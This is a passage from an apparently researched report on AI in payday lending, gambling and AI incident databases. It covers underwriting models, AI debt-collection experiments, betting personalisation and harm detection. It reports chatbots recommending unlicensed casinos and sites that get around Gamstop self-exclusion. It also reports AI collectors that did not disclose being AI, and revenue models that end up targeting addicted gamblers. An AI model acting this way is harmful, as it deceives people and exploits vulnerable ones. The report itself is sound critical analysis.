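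Courts have been less sympathetic to the apps. Crotty and Saunders count at least seven that found it plausible that the advances are loans. Most did so in early rulings that let a lawsuit continue, so these rulings don't settle the question.

### From the advertisement to the withdrawal

The federal case against Dave is mostly about how it attracted and charged customers. The FTC sued in November 2024, and the Justice Department then filed an amended complaint that also named Dave's chief executive, Jason Wilk. The agencies allege that Dave advertised instant advances of "up to $500" but very rarely offered anything close to that, and often offered nothing. They also allege that customers learned of the express fee only after giving Dave access to their bank accounts, and that many didn't know they were paying a tip or could avoid it. Dave suggested that tips would buy meals for needy children,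 but allegedly donated 10 cents for each percentage point of tip and kept the rest.

Payments Dive reports that Dave called the suit "government overreach" based on inaccuracies. Dave has since dropped tips and express fees, and the case was still running in November 2026. None of these main allegations depends on AI, since a lender could make the same false promises on a poster. Payday lenders may use AI to target advertisements, as many online businesses do, but there is little public evidence that they use it to single out people in distress.

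AI's role is much clearer in deciding who gets a loan. Dave's *What is CashAI?* describes a model that uses up to 24 months of bank transactions to produce a risk score, which determines whether a customer gets an advance and how large it is. Dave has used machine learning for this since 2019. The EU AI Act classifies the credit scoring of individuals as high-risk, but the United States has no equivalent federal category.

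Company filings show what lenders use the models for, but are weaker evidence of how well the models work. In its letter to investors for the last quarter of 2025, Dave credited a new version of CashAI with cutting the share of money at least 28 days overdue to 1.89%, while the average advance grew 20% to $214. There was no comparison group, and Dave had also changed its fees. Enova (2026), an online high-interest lender, calls itself "powered by machine learning and world-class analytics" and reports writing off 8.3% of its loans in the same quarter, after recoveries. Its annual report says it has collected more than 85 terabytes of data, but neither company's disclosures show how a model treats an individual applicant.

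A lender can have a low overdue rate even if its customers can't afford their loans. The lender wants to predict whether borrowers will repay, so it counts someone who repays on Friday and borrows again on Saturday as a success. Burks and colleagues say that 75% of app borrowers took out another advance on the day they repaid one or the day after. A more accurate model could therefore reduce the lender's risk without making the loans any safer for customers.

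Automated decisions can also be unfair. Maryland's 2025 law on wage advances exempts app lenders from the anti-discrimination protections in the state's consumer credit code. The exemption is strange for an industry that decides by algorithm, though nobody appears to have shown that an app's model discriminated in Maryland.

The evidence on tips and repeat borrowing comes mainly from lawsuits. Burks and colleagues write that New York accuses MoneyLion of using suggested tips, reminders and other nudges that brought in about $6.8 million from New Yorkers between 2018 and 2023. MoneyLion also allegedly advertised balances as high as $500 but capped single advances at less, such as $100, so that customers paid several fees to get the full amount. Temporary "boosts" raised the available balance by about 25%. DailyPay allegedly described workers who take more than two advances a week as its "long-term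 upside".

These allegations describe fixed tricks in an app's design, such as a preselected tip or a message sent whenever a balance changes, and neither requires AI. A system that learned which message each worker would respond to would be more worrying, and it wouldn't be hard to build. The best evidence that AI can sell repeat loans comes from a 2019 experiment by Luo and colleagues, in which AI callers were as good as skilled staff at getting borrowers to accept a loan renewal. Their success rate fell by 80% if they disclosed at the start of the call that they were AI.

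Even less is known about how apps time their withdrawals. A direct-to-consumer app has to collect repayment after wages arrive and before the customer spends them. It has the dates of past paydays from the customer's account, so a simple calendar rule would often be enough to time the withdrawal. A badly timed withdrawal can cause an overdraft, so better prediction could help the customer as well as the lender.

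### What the loan data measure

The Center for Responsible Lending, an advocacy group that wants a 36% rate cap, has some of the best public data on what happens to app borrowers. It analysed anonymised bank transactions from more than 5,000 low- to moderate-income users of five direct-to-consumer apps, following each person for a year from their first advance, according to CU Times' *Advocates equate payday loan apps with storefront predators* (2025).

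The Center for Responsible Lending's *Escalating Debt* reports an average rate of 383% for loans repaid in 7 to 14 days. Over the year, borrowing rose from two loans a month to four, and the share of users who borrowed from several apps in the same month rose from 16% to 42%. Heavy users paid $421 in loan and overdraft fees that year, almost three times as much as moderate users.

The group's earlier report, *Not Free*, found that overdrafts rose by 56% on average after people started using advances. Among borrowers who overdrew their accounts, 67% did so more often after their first advance. The report didn't compare borrowers with similar people who hadn't taken advances. People usually turn to a cash advance when money is getting tight, so their overdrafts might have increased anyway. The advances probably lead to more overdrafts for some of them, since fees and withdrawals leave less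 money in the account, but 56% is too high an estimate of that effect if part of the increase would have happened without the advances.

These data do not isolate the effect of AI, because they don't separate customers whom a sophisticated model approved from those whom a simple rule would have approved. The price comparison gives some reason to doubt that AI matters much, since 383% is almost the same as the 391% that a payday shop charges without needing AI.

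Lenders could measure more with records they already have. People who score just above a model's cut-off get an advance and people just below it don't, but the two groups are otherwise nearly identical. Comparing their overdrafts over the next few months would show how the advance affected them. Lenders could also measure what the AI added by comparing people who get different decisions from an old model and a new one.

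### Human and AI debt collectors

The strongest evidence on AI comes from debt collection at a lender in China. In *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied a large online consumer finance company that randomly assigned some late borrowers to AI or human callers. Half of these borrowers got AI calls from the second to the fifth day after the due date and human calls from the sixth day. The other half got human calls throughout.

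Choi and colleagues also compared debts just below and just above a limit of 300 yuan (about $42). Under the company's rule, AI kept debts up to that limit almost permanently, while people took over slightly larger ones by the sixth day. The comparison therefore gives an estimate of what happens when AI keeps the case.

The table shows how much less the company collected with AI, in percentage points of the overdue amount and adjusted for how late the money arrived.

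| Days after the due date | AI for four days, then people | Small debts left to AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 points less | 4 points less |
| 30 | 0.8 points less | 9 points less |
| 360 | 0.7 points less | About 5 points less |

In the random sample, the gap peaked at 12 points on day 5, then shrank quickly once people took over. A small gap remained a year later, however, and borrowers whom AI had called first were 2.3 points more likely to miss their next monthly payment. Starting with a weekend call or an inexperienced human collector also lowered repayment at first, but these effects faded within days.

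One reason for the gap is that AI was worse than people at getting borrowers to promise to pay. In the first call a borrower answered, AI was 21 percentage points less likely to obtain a promise. Borrowers were also less likely to keep promises they made to AI. AI called less often in the early days, but this seems to explain only a small part of the gap.

The system was primitive by current standards. It sorted replies into seven categories, answered from scripts, and spoke in a voice people easily recognised as artificial. *Artificial Intelligence, Emotional Labor, and Service Operations* reports the opposite result from two field experiments with a loan collection firm. AI agents that didn't disclose that they were AI collected 49% to 94% more than human workers when the emotion they displayed suited the situation. These experiments and the one on loan renewals suggest that a borrower's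 belief about who is calling matters a great deal. The Chinese result is therefore a poor guide to what a lender could do today with a convincing AI voice.

The experiment is also limited as evidence about payday loans because it took place at a lender in China, where regulators cap interest at 24% a year and tightly restrict calls to a borrower's "emergency contacts", who are usually parents and colleagues. Choi and colleagues measured money collected, not distress, and a collector who recovers less doesn't necessarily cause less distress. The company's AI could warn borrowers that it might inform those contacts. It also kept calling people with small debts almost twice a day for up to a year, long after human callers had eased off. Cheap, persistent automated calling could make it worthwhile for lenders to chase debts they would otherwise stop pursuing, and that seems a more plausible harm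 than superhuman persuasion.

AI can also reduce the number of calls. Boltz (2024), in *Law Review (Economics)*, summarises Zhou and Wang's randomised experiment in the Netherlands, in which an algorithm chose which late borrowers human collectors should call. The algorithm achieved higher repayment with fewer calls than collection officers did when they chose.

Some of the worst abuse by loan apps took place in India and Kenya. Apps copied the contact lists on borrowers' phones, and collectors shamed late payers in front of relatives and colleagues. Some collectors in India also circulated faked nude photographs of borrowers. Collectors relied mostly on phone permissions, photo-editing software and people willing to make the calls, and there is little sign that AI played an important part. Both countries had weak rules for app lenders when the abuse began, so these cases support a link between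 weak oversight and harm in general, but not the claim that harmful uses of AI gather where regulation is weakest.

### Can better data make credit cheaper?

Supporters of these products argue that new data let lenders serve people whom banks turn away, at a lower price than a payday shop. Leach and colleagues cite Hawkins, who thinks lenders can offer cheap advances because they know a worker's hours and wage rate. Federal data partly support this, since a CFPB analysis cited by Burks and colleagues put the annual rate on a typical employer-based advance at 109.5%, well below the storefront rate. But that saving comes from knowing what the worker has earned and collecting through payroll, neither of which requires AI.

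The case for AI is stronger for larger loans. In 2019 the CFPB published figures from Upstart, an online lender whose model also uses information such as education and work history. Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional one, and the average rate on approved loans was 16% lower. Upstart produced the figures itself, and its loans were much larger and cheaper than payday loans, but the results still show that a model can both widen access and lower prices.

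Dave doesn't seem to pass most of its savings on to its customers. A 5% fee on its average advance of $214 is $10.70. If Dave lost every dollar that was 28 days overdue, it would lose about $4 per advance. The difference isn't all profit, because Dave has other costs, such as funding, staff and marketing. Still, in its results for 2025, Dave reported that revenue per user had grown by 36%. Some of that growth comes from larger advances, which customers may well want, but Dave also named better underwriting and pricing among the ways to raise revenue per user further.

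### After the federal retreat

The CFPB was moving towards stricter rules until early 2025. It had proposed treating all earned wage access as credit, and its examiners had found companies misrepresenting tips and blocking customers from closing their accounts. Under new leadership, it moved to reduce supervision of nonbank lenders, withdrew earlier opinions and then issued the exemption for employer-based advances.

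AI harm didn't prompt the CFPB's retreat, which makes it a promising test case. No published study appears to have measured whether the retreat changed payday lenders' conduct or the number of complaints about them. A simple count of complaints wouldn't be enough, because the market is growing fast and complaints could rise even if each loan became less harmful. Dave alone lent 50% more in the last quarter of 2025 than a year earlier. Dave's most visible change, dropping tips and express fees, began in December 2024, a month after the FTC sued and before the CFPB's retreat. Dave attributed the change to positive feedback from customers.

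Other enforcers have also taken on part of the work. The Justice Department kept its case against Dave, and New York, Colorado and Baltimore have all sued app lenders. Maryland has banned the companies from soliciting tips, and Law360's *Fintech EarnIn Sues Maryland Over Tip Ban, License Delay* reports that EarnIn is challenging the ban as a violation of free speech. The CFPB's old cases can still cost lenders money, too. Law360's *CashCall Loses 'Ill-Conceived' Bid To Undo $157M CFPB Win* reports that a judge refused to lift a $157 million judgment against CashCall after about ten years of litigation, though a penalty that slow probably does little to deter lenders that expect to close sooner.

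Researchers could still use the retreat as a test by comparing complaints per loan in states that enforce their own laws with those in states that relied on the CFPB. To draw conclusions about AI, they would also need to know which lenders changed their models or prompts, and most lenders don't publish that.

### Probably the weakest of the four cases

Of the four cases, payday lending probably gives the weakest support to the claim that harmful uses of AI gather where regulation is weakest. The harm is better measured than in supplements, but most of it comes from expensive, repeated borrowing, which predates AI. Payday lending has no equivalent of the AI-generated doctors who promote supplements, or of the FBI's separate count of complaints that mention AI. The best-documented use of AI is underwriting, which closely supervised banks also do. The best experiment took place at a lender with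 a 24% rate cap and found that AI was worse than human collectors at collecting debt. Lending apps may use AI to keep people borrowing, since the companies that run them have the data and the motive, but the public evidence doesn't establish that they do.

Lenders can also seek a different regulator, which further complicates the question. In November 2026 Dave applied to become a national bank. Enova and OppFi, another high-interest lender, had tried to buy national banks but withdrew their applications that autumn after opposition from community groups and sceptical questions from regulators. Rouzer, writing for the National Consumer Law Center, which opposes Dave's application, explains that a national charter would let Dave charge rates above state caps nationwide.

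This is regulatory arbitrage towards more supervision. As a bank, Dave would have a higher oversight score, but it would escape the price limits that best protect its customers. If regulators approve the application, researchers will be able to see whether moving from state lending law to federal bank supervision changes how the company uses its model, or only how much it can charge.

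## Gambling: personal offers, harm detection and unlicensed sites

Gambling allows a fairer comparison than payday lending because licensed and offshore operators sell similar bets and games to people in the same country. Licensed operators face detailed rules on who may play. For example, the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Gaming* (2026) requires them to limit each person to one account per platform, let customers exclude themselves, and stop sending direct advertising for online games to those who do. But the act has no rule on how operators may use AI to choose offers for other customers. Offshore operators can ignore the rules for licensed operators because they have no local licence to lose.

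If harmful uses of AI gather where regulation is weakest, offshore operators should use AI more harmfully than licensed ones. But nearly all the public evidence is about licensed operators, which give interviews, publish annual reports and can be sued.

### Setting odds and choosing offers

The Australian Communications and Media Authority's *AI and interactive gambling* (2026) is a good guide to what licensed betting companies do with AI. They use it to set odds, choose offers, produce advertising and new features, and detect harmful or fraudulent play. The regulator warns that some commentary is speculative and that some operators are reluctant to disclose what they do. Much of the report's evidence comes from the companies themselves.

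Operators set odds by using a model to estimate the probability of a result, then adding a margin. If a tennis player has a 50% chance of winning, fair odds would pay $200 in total on a $100 bet. An operator might pay $191 instead, so the customer loses $4.50 on average. AI can update odds almost instantly during a match, and it lets operators offer odds on many more events. Sportradar, a sports data company, says its systems can generate about 1,500 betting opportunities in one tennis match.

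More betting opportunities let the operator take its margin more often. ProPublica's Jake Pearson, who posed as a problem gambler, placed 64 bets on the French Open in two hours. At the margin above, 64 bets of $20 would cost a customer about $58 on average, compared with 90 cents for one bet.

Choosing offers requires different predictions. In *AI and Player Risk Identification and Response* (Ghaharian, Soligo and Bischoff, 2025), a study for the Massachusetts Gaming Commission, eight gambling and AI specialists described how operators estimate what a customer is worth and how strongly the customer responds to incentives. One spoke of looking for the "sweet spot" that keeps a player depositing.

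In an invented example, a model predicts that a customer will lose $150 next month without a bonus and $210 with one that costs the operator $25. The operator gains $35 by sending the bonus, because the customer loses $60 more. Tabcorp, Australia's second-largest online betting company, has tools that fill its app with new offers for every customer each day, based partly on their behaviour.

### The same signals, two responses

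Now suppose this customer has just lost $200 in an evening, made three extra deposits and cancelled a withdrawal. This would interest both the marketing team, which wants the customer to keep gambling, and the team responsible for preventing harm, which may need to intervene.

| What the customer does | Why it may lead to a bonus | Why it may lead to an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Deposits more often | The customer is becoming more valuable | The customer may be chasing losses |
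| Cancels a withdrawal | The money is available for more bets | The customer may be struggling to stop |
| Spends much longer in the app | The customer is highly engaged | Gambling may be crowding out other activities |
| Stays away after a big loss | A bonus could bring the customer back | The customer may be trying to quit |

Both predictions can be accurate, and the outcome depends on which one the operator prioritizes. The operator could block all promotions to anyone with a high risk score, or let both systems contact the same person.

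*He Lost Everything Betting on Sports — Except for VIP Perks at DraftKings* (Pearson, Simani and Park, 2026) describes a customer who got both promotions and responsible gaming messages. Joe Early lost more than $100,000 and rose to the company's second-highest VIP level. DraftKings says it sent him hundreds of responsible gaming messages. Early doesn't remember any of them interrupting his betting, and said that customers are "getting pummeled with promos at the same time".

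*I Deliberately Bet Like a Problem Gambler. DraftKings Made Me a VIP* (Pearson and Alcantara, 2026) reports a similar result from Pearson's own test. He lost $1,800 in one night by chasing his losses with bigger bets, and the next day DraftKings invited him to try out for its VIP programme. This is one reporter's experience at one company, and it isn't clear evidence of AI, because a simple spending threshold could trigger the same invitation.

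A marketing model can exploit addiction even if nobody intends it to. If people who chase losses bet more when they get bonuses, a model trained to increase revenue will tend to send them more bonuses, even without data on who is addicted. The Massachusetts study calls this "inadvertent algorithmic exploitation". One participant suggested adding a second model to block offers that lead to compulsive play. That seems technically feasible, but the operator would have to accept lower revenue from some of its best customers.

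### How well does harm detection work?

Sweden, Denmark and the UK require operators to detect harmful gambling and intervene. A typical detection model identifies how the account records of people with a known gambling problem differ from those of other customers, then looks for similar patterns in new accounts. Developers should test the model on customers whose records they didn't use to build it.

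The Massachusetts study reviewed 68 studies of the warning signs, 43 of which tried to predict who was at risk. The best-supported signs involved payments, such as the number and size of deposits. Little research supported some signs that official guidance often recommends, including customers contacting the operator. Ghaharian and colleagues had to leave out many commercial systems because their makers disclose too little about how the systems work.

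In *The Need for Benchmarks to Advance AI-Enabled Player Risk Detection in Gambling*, Ghaharian, Dragicevic and colleagues (2025) list companies' advertised accuracy figures of more than 80%, 87% and more than 90%. They explain that the figures can't be compared because the companies may define risk differently and test on different customers, and no outsider reviews the results. According to the Australian Communications and Media Authority, Mindway AI's 87% is the minimum share of the cases identified by human experts that the company says its product can detect, which is not accuracy in the usual sense.

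A model can also be highly accurate but useless. The table uses a hypothetical group of 10,000 customers, of whom 1,000 have a gambling problem. It compares a model that never flags anybody with one that catches 87% of the problem gamblers but wrongly flags 10% of everyone else.

| | Flags nobody | Flags risky play |
|---|---|---|
| Problem gamblers caught | 0 of 1,000 | 870 of 1,000 |
| Other customers wrongly flagged | 0 of 9,000 | 900 of 9,000 |
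| Accuracy | 90% | 89.7% |

The useless model is slightly more accurate than the other one, which is far more helpful even though about half of the people it flags don't have a gambling problem. If only 1.4% of customers had a problem, the estimated rate among adults worldwide, about nine in ten of its flags would be wrong. Among online casino and slots players, the rate is about 16%, so a much smaller share of its flags would be wrong.

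Some errors are unavoidable because operators don't know enough about their customers' lives. A $1,000 loss may be trivial to one person and cause another to miss rent, even if their betting records look identical.

Ghaharian and colleagues propose shared benchmarks: standard datasets, tasks and measures that anyone could use to compare models. Other areas of AI have used these for decades. A benchmark would make the companies' claims much easier to check, but detection models often work less well for another brand or in a later year, so a good score wouldn't guarantee good results everywhere.

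Regulators do some checking after the fact. In March 2025 the UK Gambling Commission fined Corbett Bookmakers about £690,000, partly because it had not identified a customer who staked £23,674 in 13 days as potentially at risk. Spain's regulator is building its own AI system that uses more than 60 indicators to monitor licensed operators.

Detection also achieves little if the response is weak. Pearson got his first responsible gaming prompt after a week of heavy losses, and only because the law required it, not because of how he had been betting. He clicked "I Understand" and kept gambling.

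### Do personal offers increase losses?

The evidence that operators use AI to personalise offers is much stronger than the evidence that this makes customers lose more. The Australian regulator reports concerns that personalisation may intensify harmful gambling, but doesn't estimate any extra losses. The most concrete evidence it gives is that personalised advertisements can get more clicks and that, according to Tabcorp's software supplier, AI helped more customers receive offers they were likely to use.

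Personalisation probably increases gamblers' losses, since operators pay for it to earn more. But some of the extra revenue may come from customers who would otherwise have bet with a competitor and who may be no worse off. Most of the harm may also come from ordinary bonuses, with AI adding little.

In a lawsuit, the City of Baltimore (2025) makes the stronger accusation that betting platforms adjust their algorithms to target people likely to have gambling disorders. The city cites press reports as evidence, and no court has confirmed the accusation.

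An operator could settle much of the question by randomly giving some customers offers chosen by AI and others offers of the same value chosen by a simple rule, then comparing the two groups' losses, late-night deposits and requests for self-exclusion. Many online companies run similar experiments to increase revenue, but it is difficult to get an operator to measure harm as well and publish the result.

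### The Sky Betting case

A British lawsuit came close to making this kind of targeting unlawful. The claimant, known as RTM, was a problem gambler who used Sky Betting and Gaming between 2017 and 2019. The company placed cookies on his devices, processed his data and sent him targeted marketing. He argued that this was unlawful and made him gamble and lose more than he otherwise would have.

In 2025 the High Court ruled in RTM's favour on liability. The company had relied on his consent, and he had taken deliberate steps that indicated he consented. But the judge found that he hadn't truly consented in his own mind, that his gambling problem had impaired his ability to choose freely, and that the quality of his consent fell below the legal standard. The judge therefore held that all of the disputed activity was unlawful. If that reasoning had stood, operators could hardly have relied on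 consent from any customer with a serious gambling problem, even one who had ticked every consent box.

The Court of Appeal set the decision aside on 21 April 2026. Its summary of *RTM v Bonne Terre Ltd* (2026) explains that the test for consent is objective. A company has to show that the customer clearly indicated agreement, and that this indication was freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. It doesn't have to prove what the customer was thinking, and the customer's vulnerability is irrelevant to this test.

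The company and the Information Commissioner, who enforces British data protection law, had both argued that a company's knowledge of a customer's gambling problem was relevant to consent, but the court rejected that too. It also held that the trial judge had approached consent in a way that was unfair to the company, had no proper basis for finding that the company used cookies to send RTM personalised marketing, and was wrong to treat profiling for marketing as necessarily unlawful.

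The Court of Appeal sent RTM's case back to the High Court, so he hasn't lost it. Neither court measured how much the marketing added to his losses. But the ruling makes data protection law less effective against offers aimed at addicted customers. Gambling regulators could still restrict such offers directly, because the ruling concerns consent under that law.

### Unlicensed sites and the chatbots that recommend them

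Nobody knows precisely how large the offshore market is. Australians spent about A$12.45 billion on online gambling in 2024, and 20% of that, or roughly A$2.5 billion, went to online casinos, which are illegal there. Yield Sec, a market intelligence company, estimates that illegal online gambling revenue in the European Union was more than €80 billion in 2024, or 71% of the total, which would leave only about €33 billion for legal sites. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the Australian one counts only casinos, but the European one still needs independent confirmation before anyone relies on it.

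AI chatbots can lead customers to unlicensed gambling sites. In *AI chatbots lure vulnerable gamblers to unlicensed betting websites*, Peigné and Portocarrero (2026) tested seven chatbots in ten European countries over two weeks for the newsroom Investigate Europe. Three quarters of the replies recommended gambling sites without a European licence.

Many of the prompts asked for such sites, or nearly did. One requested the "top 10 online casinos not on Gamstop in the UK". Gamstop is the British scheme that lets people block themselves from every licensed gambling site, so someone asking this may well be trying to get around their own block. All seven chatbots named sites that could help them do so. Other prompts asked for casinos that don't require proof of age.

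Chatbots also recommended unlicensed sites in response to more innocent prompts, when reporters asked for casinos with the best bonuses and fast payouts. ChatGPT listed ten in Greece, all on the Greek regulator's blacklist. This is more worrying for ordinary customers, who may not know the sites are illegal. But Peigné and Portocarrero don't break down the three-quarters figure by prompt, so we can't tell from it how often an ordinary question leads to an unlicensed site.

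The chatbots also behaved differently from one another:

- Grok, Meta AI and Google's Gemini recommended unlicensed operators in every country when asked for sites without identity checks or outside self-exclusion schemes. Meta AI called casinos without identity checks the "Holy Grail!"
- ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot sometimes added warnings. In France, Copilot listed ten casinos without identity checks but said it didn't encourage their use.
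- Le Chat, from the French company Mistral AI, routinely promoted illegal sites, including in France.
- Claude, from Anthropic, was the most likely to avoid naming unlicensed operators at all.

OpenAI said that ChatGPT is trained to refuse requests that facilitate illicit behaviour, and that it had done so in this case, giving factual information and lawful alternatives. This seems inconsistent with the Greek list. Microsoft cited Copilot's safety systems and human review. Meta, X, Mistral AI, Anthropic and Google didn't respond.

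Paulo Dimas, who heads Portugal's Center for Responsible AI, blames the training data. He says illegal operators flood the internet with promotional pages, and that models pick up their marketing language. A participant in the Massachusetts study said that affiliate marketers are already trying to influence what chatbots recommend. Both could happen without any deal between the chatbot companies and the casinos.

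The test only partly supports the claim that harmful uses of AI gather where regulation is weakest. Weak oversight of offshore casinos makes recommending them more dangerous, but the recommendations came from general-purpose chatbots made by large technology companies. The test also did not include ordinary search engines, which may return many of the same sites, or measure how many people follow the chatbots' advice.

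None of this shows how offshore casinos use AI. Researchers could learn more by repeating Pearson's experiment at licensed and unlicensed sites, with the same deposits and pattern of losses, and counting the bonuses and warnings from each. If licensed sites sent just as many bonuses to someone chasing losses, licensing would seem to do little about this particular harm. The experiment would need many accounts and couldn't show directly whether AI chose the offers, but it wouldn't depend on offshore operators disclosing anything.

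### New rules for AI in betting

In March 2026, a Connecticut legislative committee voted 18 to 2 for a bill that would have barred sports betting platforms from using AI to track a person's bets, create targeted offers or invent new products, such as bets on single moments in a game. The bill made an exception for tracking bets to identify problem gamblers, according to an analysis by the legislature's research office, OLR (2026).

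The final version, Public Act 26-53, which the governor signed on 19 May 2026, contains no AI provision. It also omits the bill's proposed limits on cancelling withdrawals and its proposed ban on sending promotions to people waiting for a withdrawal. It still includes limits on advertising at universities, a required helpline for customers, and a study of prediction markets, where people trade contracts on the outcomes of events.

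New York is still considering a ban on AI-customised offers. The state's Gaming Commission formally proposed two rules on 9 October 2026 (Pearson, 2026, *New York Plans Stronger Sports Betting Regulation to Curb Gambling Addiction*). The first would stop companies from using AI to customise bonuses or bets, and would apply to every gambling licensee in the state, not only sportsbooks (Tupikova, 2026, *New York Proposes Banning AI-Tailored Gambling Offers*). The second would require sportsbooks to identify at-risk customers by fixed thresholds and check in with them, following guidelines that New Jersey already uses. A leading advocate for reform dismissed the package as "the appearance of reform".

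The governor's announcement *Keeping New Yorkers Safe* (2026) lists all the thresholds in the commission's March draft. Some are very high, such as depositing more than $10,000 in a day or betting more than $1 million in 90 days. Joe Early bet more than $1 million over two years, which averages about $125,000 per 90 days if he spread it evenly. Other thresholds are so low that someone who makes three bets on Monday, four on Tuesday and five on Wednesday would meet one of them. The large-sum tests could therefore miss serious problems, while the low thresholds could flag many casual bettors.

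The SAFE Bet Act, a bill in Congress, would set federal standards for state-licensed sports betting. These include limits on deposits and bets and regular checks on whether customers can afford their gambling, according to the Taiwanese news report *美民主黨議員促賭博改革 防沉迷、護消費權益* (何, 2026). As introduced, the bill would also restrict the use of AI to track bettors and target offers at them. Its sponsors, Senator Richard Blumenthal and Representative Paul Tonko, were still campaigning for it in September 2026, and it will lapse in January 2027 if Congress doesn't pass it by then. The American Gaming Association, which represents the legal industry, opposes federal involvement and says state regulators already protect consumers well enough.

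Blumenthal is also investigating the industry's VIP programmes. SBC Americas' *Blumenthal steps up VIP probe by quizzing leading sportsbooks, prediction markets* (2026) reports that he widened the inquiry in October. If the inquiry produces internal documents, they could show whether AI helps select VIPs, something customers like Early can't see.

Prediction markets could weaken any state ban. Tonko (2026), in *I'm Fighting to Hold Betting Companies Accountable*, calls their products "functionally identical" to sports bets, but their operators say they offer financial instruments, and a federal agency oversees the markets. A New York rule for gambling licensees might therefore push some customers towards companies it doesn't cover, including offshore sites.

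The European Union's AI Act bans some systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities, but it is unclear how this applies to betting. One participant in the Massachusetts study thought that gambling addiction was "squarely within the sights" of the law. Another expected regulators to treat gambling marketing as only a medium risk.

### Would a ban on AI tracking stop harm detection?

A ban on all AI tracking would stop more advanced harm detection, which depends on following each customer's behaviour over time. Connecticut's bill avoided this with its exception for identifying problem gamblers. New York's March draft also did not restrict such monitoring, according to Legal Sports Report's *New York Sports Betting Regulator Proposes Using Biometrics For All Bets*.

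Even a ban without an exception wouldn't stop all harm detection. New York's thresholds are simple counts of money, time and actions, which an ordinary database can apply. But the ban would end the ability to combine dozens of weak signals, which may matter most for people whose losses are ruinous to them but too small to cross a fixed limit.

An exception creates a different problem, because operators could collect data to protect customers and then use it to sell to them. A model that finds people who can't stop betting would also be useful to an unscrupulous marketing team. To enforce the exception, a regulator would need staff who understand the operator's systems and have access to them. The Massachusetts study found that regulators' knowledge of AI generally lags behind the industry's.

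A ban on AI-tailored offers also has obvious loopholes. An operator could send a bonus to everyone who lost more than $500 last week, or have a human VIP host choose the recipients. It could also argue that its statistical model isn't AI. A participant in the Massachusetts study observed that the industry now uses "AI" for what it used to call machine learning, and a ban would give operators a good reason to return to the older term.

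A simpler rule would forbid operators from sending promotions to anyone they have identified as at risk, however they chose the offer. New York's March draft would bar operators from sending direct advertising to these customers. New Jersey has proposed the same, and customers there would stay on the at-risk list until they had gone 180 days without meeting any of the criteria (Focus Gaming News, *New Jersey proposes mandatory responsible gaming rules*). Such a rule would have prevented VIP invitations to anyone on the list, whether a person, a spending threshold or a model selected them.

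The drawback is that operators would have a reason to identify fewer people, since they could no longer market to those they identified. Fixed thresholds reduce this incentive because a regulator can check account records to see whether operators applied them. A regulator that also wanted operators to use AI detection would need an independent way to tell whether an operator had designed its model to miss people.

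## Comparing harm across industries, including closely supervised ones

The evidence on supplements, crypto, payday lending and gambling mostly comes from looking at one industry at a time, so it can't show whether harmful uses of AI are more common there than in banking or medicine. AI incident databases cover every industry, but in their current form they can't support that comparison either.

### How the databases collect cases

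Contributors send news articles, court filings and other reports to the AI Incident Database, and human editors group them into incidents. By spring 2026 it had received 5,866 submissions, 84% of them from 123 named people, according to figures in Mengesha and colleagues. By the end of July its incident numbering had reached 1,618.

Because so few people are involved, one person's curiosity can change the totals. Atherton (2026), an editor, explains in *AI Incident Roundup* how reports of manipulated media around Kosovo's election led him to work backwards through local coverage. At least 15 of the 148 incidents added between May and July 2026 concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. The previous roundup listed 109 new incidents, but the increase is little evidence of growing harm, because editors were also working through older cases.

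The OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that relies on software instead. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the steps:

1. A news platform processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event.
2. A small language model discards events that look irrelevant. A larger one labels the rest as incidents, where harm occurred, or hazards, where it plausibly could.
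3. The models then classify each article separately, and the event takes the most common label.
4. Another model writes a summary and adds tags for industry and type of harm, using three of the articles.

On 5 December 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,660 incidents and hazards, up from 14,530 in the spring. One of that day's entries was a $10 million programme by the crypto exchange Binance to prepare for AI threats to encryption, a precaution that harmed nobody. The monitor gathers articles about an event for four days, and later articles are likely to start a new entry, so one harm can be counted twice if a lawsuit is filed a month after an accident.

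Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, combined both databases with a third, AIAAIC. They removed duplicates and OECD entries that involved no actual harm or no AI. That left 9,001 incidents since 2016, of which 6,129 came from the OECD.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify about 1,600 incidents collected by the AI Incident Database, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* The categories come from *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), which sorts AI risks into seven domains and 24 subdomains. Two expert reviewers independently rated ten incidents for the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026). Their agreement on severity was 0.31, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If experts differ this much, a ranking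 of industries by severity would be unreliable no matter who did the rating.

### Can the four industries be separated out?

None of these databases has a category for supplements, crypto, payday lending or gambling.

| Data | Largest groups | Where the four industries go |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database, 148 incidents added May–July 2026 | Scams and impersonation 27; political influence 25; errors in legal and other formal records 19 | Mostly scams |
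| AI Incident Database, subset labelled by hand | Information and communication 82; arts, entertainment and recreation 35; transport 28; finance and insurance only 7 | Retail, finance, and entertainment |
| MIT tracker | Malicious actors 35%; system failures 22% | Mostly fraud and scams |
| OECD monitor | About 19,660 incidents and hazards in all | Finance, healthcare, media and others |

The sector counts in the second row come from the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*. They cover only a few hundred cases, so the low count for finance is weak evidence against the concentration claim. The MIT figures come from the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, which also gives a much larger share for malicious actors, 57%, in 2025 alone. Of the 426 incidents involving malicious actors, 329 were fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. This is consistent with AI harm following fraud,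 but it doesn't show which industries the fraud was in.

The scam group in Atherton's list includes deepfakes promoting a honey supplement as an Alzheimer's treatment, three crypto scams, a fake loan offer and two scams aimed at people who had lost their dogs. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's industry scheme is no finer, since its *Finance and Insurance* category groups banks, insurers, investment firms and payment processors together. The OECD paper *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* uses 14 themes, such as child safety and cyberattacks, which cut across industries.

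The OECD also labels similar incidents inconsistently. *AI-Generated Deepfake Doctors Spread Health Misinformation on Social Media*, about fake doctors selling supplements to menopausal women, appears under healthcare and media and lists only economic harm. *Deepfake Doctors Promote Fake Medical Treatments on TikTok*, about a very similar campaign, appears under those sectors and consumer products, and lists six types of harm, including physical injury.

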